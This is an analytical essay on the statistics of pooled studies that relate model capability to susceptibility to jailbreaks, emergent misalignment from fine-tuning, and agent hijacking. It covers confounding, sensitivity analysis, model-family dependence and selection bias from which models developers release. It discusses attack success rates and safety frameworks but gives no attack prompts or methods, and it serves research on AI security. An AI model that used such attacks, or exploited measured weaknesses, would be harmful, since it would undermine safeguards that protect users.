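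In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) call a variable a *bad control* if adjusting for it makes an estimate worse. A capability score can be a bad control because researchers usually measure it after alignment training. That training may have raised the score by teaching the model to follow instructions, or lowered it by teaching the model to refuse some of the questions.

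Suppose one unit of alignment training directly lowers susceptibility by 0.3 but also raises capability by 0.5, and each unit of capability raises susceptibility by 0.6, perhaps because the model follows elaborate jailbreaks better. The indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3, so the total effect is zero. A regression that controls for capability estimates the effect of alignment training as −0.3. That estimate would be right for a developer who could add alignment training without changing capability, but a developer whose training changes both would get no protection.

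It is legitimate to estimate the direct effect of −0.3, but controlling for a mediator gives the right answer only if nothing unmeasured affects both the mediator and the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, yet among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so when a non-smoker's baby has low birth weight, the cause must be something else, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous.

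The same can happen with models. Say the capability score is the sum of alignment training and pretraining quality, which are unrelated to each other. Each unit of pretraining quality lowers susceptibility by 0.5, and alignment training has no effect:

susceptibility = −0.5 × pretraining quality = −0.5 × score + 0.5 × alignment training

A regression that controls for the score would give alignment training a coefficient of +0.5, wrongly suggesting that it makes models more susceptible, because among models with equal scores, those with more alignment training had worse pretraining. Without the control, the coefficient would correctly be zero. The example exaggerates how much alignment training contributes to benchmark scores. If the contribution were a fifth as large, the false coefficient would be +0.1.

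Whether to control for alignment training when estimating the effect of capability on susceptibility depends on why capability and alignment training rise together. If alignment training improves capability and also lowers susceptibility, it is a confounder, and researchers should control for it. But developers may also give more capable models more safety training because those models are more dangerous. Alignment training is then a mediator, and controlling for it estimates only what would happen if a developer made a model more capable without extra safety work. A regulator may care most about that estimate, but a forecast of how easily attackers will jailbreak next year's models should include the effect of the extra safety work.

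Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring capability before alignment training. For open model families that include a base model, they can use the base model's benchmark scores, which later training can't have changed. Where no base model is available, they could use pretraining compute, which has a correlation of 0.965 with the capability of base models and isn't affected by alignment training. The jailbreak correlations in *Safetywashing* were weaker with compute than with the capability score, though some of that drop may come from leaving out the five models without compute figures.

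Newer models get more capability from the same amount of compute, so compute and capability are probably less correlated in a sample that spans several years. A capability score from before alignment training can also be a bad control, since Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for variables fixed before the treatment can create or amplify bias.

### How strong would a hidden variable have to be?

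No regression can include everything that developers do differently. *Sensitivity analysis* therefore asks how strongly a missing variable would have to relate to both predictor and outcome to change the conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett summarise the answer in a *robustness value*. For a regression with one predictor, the calculation starts from the correlation r:

f² = r²/(1 − r²)

robustness value = ½ [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

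For the correlation of 0.67 between model size and emergent misalignment, f² is 0.81 and the robustness value is 0.58. A hidden variable could therefore eliminate the correlation if it explained 58% of the variance in size and 58% of the variance in misalignment that size leaves unexplained. In terms of ordinary correlations, a variable that correlated at about 0.82 with both size and misalignment would be enough, since 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67.

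A weaker variable could make the result statistically insignificant. For this, Cinelli and Hazlett's second version of the measure gives 0.18. The same calculation for other results in pooled studies gives (all values calculated here):

| Result | Models | Susceptibility correlation | To eliminate the correlation | To make it insignificant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, Panfilov and colleagues | 25 | −0.91 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
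| Medical fine-tuning, Schreiber and Goldstein | 12 | +0.90 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein | 13 | +0.67 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Model-written jailbreaks, Ren and colleagues | 26 | +0.43 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Agent hijacking, 2025 competition | 19 | −0.31 | 0.28 | Already insignificant |

The first robustness value doesn't depend on the number of models, so a study of 1,000 models with a correlation of 0.67 would also have a value of 0.58. Adding models would only bring the second value closer to the first.

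A robustness value of 0.58 would be reassuring in many fields. The guide to *sensemakr*, a software package for this analysis, uses the example of a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages were more in favour of peace. The robustness value there is only 0.14, but the attackers had little information about individuals and dropped crude bombs, so it is hard to think of a hidden variable that explains 14% of the variation in who was injured within a village. According to the guide, the analysis can't show whether a strong enough hidden variable exists, so readers have to judge that from what they know about the case.

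Very strong hidden variables are easy to find with language models. A variable that correlated with size at 0.965, as closely as compute does with capability, would need to explain only about 6% of the variation in misalignment that size leaves unexplained to eliminate the 0.67 correlation (calculated here). The learning rate might be such a variable, since Schreiber and Goldstein set it by a scaling rule. If that rule depends mostly on size, no regression on these 13 models can separate the learning rate's effect from that of size.

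Model family is another candidate, which Schreiber and Goldstein mention. In their results for individual models, misalignment has a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of size, giving a robustness value of 0.66. Family explains 56% of the variance in the logarithm of size and 58% of the variance in misalignment that size leaves unexplained, so it is nearly strong enough to explain away the correlation. Giving each family its own baseline lowers the estimated effect of a tenfold increase in size from 1.31 points to 0.74, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +1.73 (all calculated here, with GPT-4o as its own family). Some of that drop may be chance, since five baselines will fit a good deal of the noise in 13 results.

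A third possibility is the content of the safety data, which developers rarely disclose. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which prompts succeeded against different models. The researchers had predicted that copies from the same training run would remain very similar after safety training on different data. Instead, changing the safety data affected which prompts succeeded more than changing the run did. The correlation between copies with different safety data was 0.26 lower than between separate runs with the same recipe. But the test covered only three base models and two sets of safety data, and almost all of the difference came from prompts from one source, WildJailbreak. Also, two models vulnerable to different prompts could still have the same overall attack success rate.

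Dalal, Horng and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* that adding controls can increase the remaining bias when the controls are stand-ins for something unmeasured and relate strongly to the predictor. If a capability score correlates at 0.9 with alignment training, controlling for it leaves 19% of the variance in alignment training. A hidden variable unrelated to the score then causes 5.3 times as much bias as it would without the control, because its covariance with alignment training stays the same while the variance shrinks.

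Robustness values can also be misleading when a regression has controls. According to *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022), earlier methods of sensitivity analysis can give wrong answers when the controls correlate with the missing variable. A capability score almost certainly correlates with a developer's budget, so a high robustness value from a regression that controls for capability is less trustworthy than one from a well-designed natural experiment.

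### What control can still add

Statistical control can rule out some explanations even when it can't identify the right one. In the worked example, measurement error produced a false alignment coefficient of 0.23. Under the same assumptions, a false coefficient of 0.60 would require a capability score with a reliability below 0.25, which is far less reliable than any serious benchmark. A researcher who found a coefficient of 0.60 could therefore conclude that measurement error in the capability score didn't explain all of it, if capability's true effect was no larger than the example assumes.

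Controlling for a variable that affects susceptibility but is unrelated to capability or alignment training makes the estimates more precise without biasing them. One example is random variation in how many attackers each model faced. Control also helps when it makes a correlation disappear, as in the study of ten models in ten languages. This doesn't prove that capability has no effect, but it shows that the original correlation was poor evidence for one.

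Forecasting may not require separating the effects of capability and alignment training. If developers keep raising both together, the sum of the two coefficients, which is well estimated, is enough to predict how susceptible their next models will be to attacks. The forecast will fail if someone releases a highly capable model with little safety training, which is the case that worries people most.

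*Ridge regression* gives steadier estimates when predictors are collinear. It adds a penalty, usually written λ(b1² + b2²), that pulls both coefficients towards zero. In the earlier example, the ordinary coefficients were +0.16 for capability and −0.84 for alignment training. If the penalty is added to the average squared error, they become −0.14 and −0.48 with λ = 0.2, and −0.19 and −0.35 with λ = 0.5.

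The ridge penalty has changed the sign of capability's coefficient, although the data are the same. The penalty tends to spread an effect across correlated predictors. This often improves predictions for new models, but it isn't evidence that both predictors affect susceptibility. If only alignment training affected susceptibility, ridge regression would still attribute part of that effect to capability.

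*Bayesian regression* makes the added assumptions explicit. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a statement of which coefficients are plausible, and updates it with the data. If the prior for each coefficient has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior standard deviation is 0.71 for both the sum of the coefficients and the difference between them. Data from the 13 models in the example reduce it to 0.22 for the sum but only to 0.58 for the difference (calculated here), so the researcher learns a lot about the combined effect but very little about which variable causes it.

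A prior can help more if it comes from outside evidence, such as experiments that give copies of one model different amounts of safety training. If those experiments estimated the effect of alignment training to within 0.1, the pooled data would give a much more precise estimate of the effect of capability, because the sum of the two effects is already known fairly precisely. This works only if the experimental effect also applies to the models in the pool, and experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether more safety training makes a model more or less durable under fine-tuning.

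## How many independent models are there, and which ones are missing?

Most of the confidence intervals so far treat each model as a separate piece of evidence. But developers reuse data, code and safety methods from one model to the next, so a developer's second model usually adds less evidence than its first. Outsiders also see only the models that developers release, and the choice of which to release can create a correlation between capability and susceptibility that didn't exist among all the models trained.

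### How alike are related models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing, and 42% across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 13%. In the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture.

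Models from different companies also make similar mistakes, especially when the models are accurate. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different developers gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was 74% (calculated here from the regression). Having the same developer added only two percentage points. Frontier models from different companies may therefore be less independent than weaker models.

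Some models are related in ways that outsiders can't see. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, yet Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Grouping models by developer would count these two as unrelated.

The similarity between models depends on what researchers measure, so models that make the same exam mistakes may not share security failures. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. By contrast, *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they change a model's responses and found correlations near zero between models from different families. The only meaningful correlation, 0.44, was between two OpenAI models.

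Evidence suggests that models in the same family share weaknesses to attacks. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues found that attacks transferred well between models from the same provider, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that share weaknesses can still differ in overall ASR, but there is some evidence that overall safety also varies by family. *SAGE* (2025), a framework for safety testing, found Llama 2 models the safest and Mistral and Phi-3 models significantly less safe, with no apparent trend by size.

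### How much are 26 models worth?

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variance that lies between groups. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) applies it to proposed code changes grouped by software repository. An ICC of 0.4 there means 40% of the variance lies between repositories and the rest within them. In a pooled attack study, the groups are model families.

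If n models come from families of m models each, they carry as much information about the average ASR as this number of independent models:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (m − 1)·ICC)

The effective sample size equals the number of models if the ICC is 0 and the number of families if the ICC is 1, because models in a family are then interchangeable.

The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* come from nine families. Eight are Qwen1.5 models. Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon have three each, Gemma, Llama 3, Yi and DeepSeek have two each, and DBRX has one. The average family has 2.9 models, so if we assume an intraclass correlation of 0.6 within families, the effective number of independent models is 26/(1 + 1.9 × 0.6), or about 12. It would be about 17 with a correlation of 0.3 and about 10 with 0.9.

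Even 12 is slightly too high, because the families are unequal in size. If every model counts equally, the large Qwen1.5 family dominates the average and the effective sample size is only 9. Giving less weight to models from large families raises it to about 12 (both figures calculated here).

The loss in effective sample size is smaller for a correlation, because dependence greatly reduces it only if both variables cluster by family. Capability hardly does in this sample. Qwen1.5 models alone range from the lowest capability score, −7.56, to the seventh highest, 2.46, and the capability scores that Ren and colleagues list have an ICC of only about 0.19. A common approximation replaces the ICC in the formula with the product of the two variables' ICCs, here 0.19 × 0.6, and adjusts m for unequal family sizes. This gives an effective sample size of about 19 (calculated here).

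Having fewer independent models can change a conclusion. In *Safetywashing*, the 95% confidence interval for model-written jailbreaks excludes zero with 26 independent models but includes it with 19 (−0.03 to +0.74) and with 12 (−0.19 to +0.81), as calculated here.

### When the pooled trend points the wrong way

Family membership can also change the sign of a correlation. The following six models are invented.

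| Family | Capability score | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 |
| First | 50 | 25 |
| First | 60 | 30 |
| Second | 60 | 5 |
| Second | 70 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 15 |

Within each family, ASR rises by 0.5 points for every point of capability, and the correlation is +1. Across all six models, the fitted line falls by 0.25 points for every point of capability, and the correlation is −0.38.

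The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within families, which is +0.5, and the slope between family averages. The second family is on average 20 points more capable than the first and has an ASR 15 points lower, so the slope between families is −0.75. Of the total variation in capability, 40% is within families and 60% is between them, so the pooled slope is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.25.

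Statisticians call such a reversal *Simpson's paradox*. According to *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025), the name dates from 1972 and refers to a 1951 paper by Simpson, though Pearson and Yule had described similar effects around 1900.

The second developer might do more safety work. If so, the slope within families is a better estimate of how susceptibility changes when a developer makes a model more capable and changes nothing else. The pooled slope could still be more useful to a customer who knows only a model's benchmark score and wants to guess how easy it is to attack.

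### What family baselines repair and what they cost

A family fixed effect recovers the +0.5 slope. In the invented example, the regression fits exactly, with ASR equal to 0.5 × capability for the first family and 0.5 × capability − 25 for the second. The −25 absorbs every difference between the two families that is constant across their members, including unmeasured ones. This is why Bowen and colleagues used a separate baseline for each series when they studied poisoned training data.

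A family baseline doesn't account for changes within the family. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared larger Pro models with smaller Flash models in two generations of Google's Gemini, using a sycophancy score where higher is worse. Pro scored worse than Flash in generation 2.5 (1.94 against 1.71) but slightly better in generation 3.0 (1.46 against 1.53). A regression with one baseline and one slope for all Gemini models would average these opposite effects and mix up the effect of size with the effect of whatever Google changed between generations.

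The same caution applies to comparisons of two models. In *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026), Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave safer answers than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The smaller model correctly referred users to professional care in 98.7% of cases, compared with 91.3% for the larger one. But the larger model was also newer, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

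Fixed effects also discard information, which is a problem in small samples. In the *Safetywashing* sample, DBRX would drop out of the comparison because it is the only model from its family. The regression would estimate the effect of capability only from differences within families, which account for 57% of the variance in capability. The eight Qwen1.5 models supply 59% of that within-family variation (both figures calculated here), so the result would mostly describe how susceptibility changes as Qwen1.5 gets bigger.

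Errors in the capability score also matter more within families. If a score has a reliability of 0.8 across all models and 57% of its variance lies within families, its reliability within families is only about 0.65, assuming that the errors don't cluster by family (calculated here). If a developer gives all its models the same safety training, the effect becomes part of the baseline and can't be estimated separately.

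*Clustered standard errors* leave the estimate unchanged and adjust its confidence interval for errors that models in the same family share. In the invented example, the pooled slope would stay at −0.25, so they can't undo Simpson's paradox. With only nine families, one of which contains almost a third of the models, the usual formula also tends to make the intervals too narrow.

The wild cluster bootstrap usually does better with few families. It randomly flips the signs of all the errors in a family together and checks how often the result looks as strong as the real one. With five families there are only 32 ways to choose the signs, so the p-value from the simplest version of the method can't fall below 0.06, however strong the relation is.

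Dividing models into families is a simplification. Linguists face the same problem because languages are not independent either. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that using one baseline per language family leaves out the structure within each family and treats the members of every family as equally closely related. Linguists increasingly use an evolutionary tree instead, with branch lengths that show how much two languages have diverged.

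*PhyloLM* (2024) built such trees for language models by comparing their outputs. Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models formed distinct branches, while GPT-3, OPT and some Falcon models overlapped more. An analyst could use the distances between models instead of family labels. But a tree gives each model only one parent, and some models have two. For example, DeepSeek's retrained Llama descends from both Llama and R1.

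### How release decisions create correlations

Selection bias can appear even if all the models are independent and every measurement is perfect. In a set of nine invented models, one for each combination of three capability levels and three susceptibility levels, the correlation between capability and susceptibility is zero.

Developers could use either of two rules to decide which of these models to release. Under a *benefit rule*, they release a model only if its capability level is at least as high as its susceptibility level, because a model that is easier to attack has to be useful enough to justify the risk. Under a *safety rule*, they release a model only if the two levels add up to 4 or less, so a more capable model has to be harder to attack. The table shows which rules allow each model's release.

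| | Susceptibility 1 | Susceptibility 2 | Susceptibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 1 | Both | Safety rule | Safety rule |
| Capability 2 | Both | Both | Neither |
| Capability 3 | Both | Benefit rule | Benefit rule |

Each rule releases six models. The benefit rule excludes the weak, susceptible models, so the correlation between capability and susceptibility among the released models is +0.5. The safety rule excludes the capable, susceptible ones, which makes the correlation −0.5. If developers applied both rules, only four models would remain, and the correlation would be zero again.

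Both correlations are real among released models and would help predict the susceptibility of another released model. They are misleading only if we interpret them as effects of capability. Controlling for family doesn't remove the bias if each developer applies the same rule to its own models, because the bias then arises within every family.

The grid is crude, and each rule removes a third of the models. A smoother version assumes that capability and susceptibility are independent and normally distributed, and that the safety rule puts a limit on their sum (values calculated here):

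| Share of models held back | Correlation among released models |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.17 |
| 25% | −0.30 |
| 50% | −0.47 |

A benefit rule reverses the signs. The middle row matches the combined estimate of −0.30 from the three studies of agent hijacking, so a strict safety rule that held back a quarter of models could produce that estimate even if capability had no effect. This kind of rule couldn't plausibly produce the −0.91 implied by the jailbreak trend in Panfilov and colleagues, because developers would have to hold back more than 99.9% of their models.

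### Which rule do developers follow?

Official safety frameworks mostly resemble the safety rule. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below certain thresholds, or if Anthropic had put stronger safeguards in place. The policy's first version went further by committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI adds that such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

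Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a rewrite that took effect in February, still pairs higher capability with stronger protection. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers, access controls and continual testing for jailbreaks. But the company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

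The same document has an element of the benefit rule. It requires regular risk reports that explain whether Anthropic believes a model's benefits justify its risks. A developer that reasons this way might tolerate a weakness in a very useful model that it wouldn't tolerate in a mediocre one.

These frameworks concern catastrophic misuse and loss of control, so they give a developer more reason to hold back a model that helps with biological weapons than one that writes insecure code. They also apply to frontier models, whereas many models in the pooled studies are small and open. The bias is therefore probably strongest for jailbreaks on the most dangerous topics, in samples with many frontier models.

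A developer can also repair a model instead of holding it back. If developers reduce the susceptibility of the three models in the grid that fail the safety rule until they just pass, then release all nine, the correlation becomes −0.60 (calculated here), slightly stronger than when those three stay private. Here no models are missing, and capability does lower susceptibility, but only because developers respond to higher capability with more safety work. We can't tell from public data whether developers repaired the failing models or withheld them.

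### Models that outsiders rarely see

Developers hold some models back from release. In August 2026, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) described two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, the stronger of which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. That model solved 62.8% of 449 internal research problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, and Anthropic had no plan to release it, according to 吕's article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (2026).

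Three months later, Anthropic slowed down more deliberately. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

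A training delay only changes when a model appears, but a pause in releases can keep finished models out of public studies. Neither is evidence that the missing models were easier to attack. Leaving out models only because they are very capable narrows the range of capability, which weakens the correlation but needn't change the slope. Exclusion can create a correlation where none exists only if it depends on both capability and susceptibility.

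Model versions with fewer safeguards are a more serious gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company ran Claude models without their cyber safeguards for testing, and that the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 in this state. Like OpenAI's helpful-only models, such versions combine high capability with little protection, so they would help a regression separate the effects of the two. Public data almost never includes them, or versions that developers discarded because their safety training failed.

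Models can also drop out between an attack and its analysis. The 2025 agent competition included several unreleased models, but the benchmark built from it covered only publicly available ones. At least five of the 22 competition models are missing from the 19 in the benchmark (calculated here), so the correlation of −0.31 excludes them too.

Which models are missing also depends on the type of study. Most fine-tuning attacks require a model's weights, so studies of them consist almost entirely of open models and miss most of the frontier. This narrows the range of capability, which can hide a real correlation. If the true correlation were −0.60 and the capability scores in a study had half the standard deviation of the full range of models, the measured correlation would be about −0.35 (calculated here).

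Companies also retire closed models, after which outsiders can't test them with newer attacks. The data then include only old results for those models, while outsiders can still test open models from the same period.

Researchers can't analyse a model if they lack its scores. Ren and colleagues, for example, left out models without a Chatbot Arena rating when they analysed that benchmark. Kim and colleagues could use model size and architecture in their Hugging Face analysis but not in their Helm analysis, because developers of closed models often don't disclose these details. *ModelLens* (2026), which uses public leaderboards to recommend models, warns that these leaderboards may favour popular model families and represent closed models poorly.

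### Weights, bounds and access

Researchers can correct for selection by giving more weight to models of a kind that developers rarely release. If developers released one in four capable and susceptible models, each released one would count four times. This requires knowing the probability of release, which outsiders don't know. The correction also fails when that probability is zero, as it is for three of the nine models in the grid, because there are no released models of those kinds to weight.

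Bounds require less information. Suppose the developers in the grid disclose the capability of the three models they held back under the safety rule, but not their susceptibility. We can then try every possible combination of susceptibility levels for those three. The correlation across all nine models lies between −0.60 and +0.17 (calculated here). This range includes the true value of zero, but also values that would indicate fairly strong protection. If we don't know how many models are missing, we can't calculate such a range.

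Medical researchers have started to develop tighter methods. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on how far selection could have distorted a model's measured performance, without requiring full knowledge of how patients entered the data. The researchers tested it on simulated data and real patient records. To use this method, pooled attack studies would need a version for correlations and some information about what developers withhold.

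The best correction is to test the missing models. Anthropic's chief executive says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who get access similar to an employee's. With enough access, they could run the same attacks on released, unreleased and discarded versions and publish the results without publishing the models. This would remove much of the selection bias for one company, but it would do little about dependence, because all the versions would come from the same developer.
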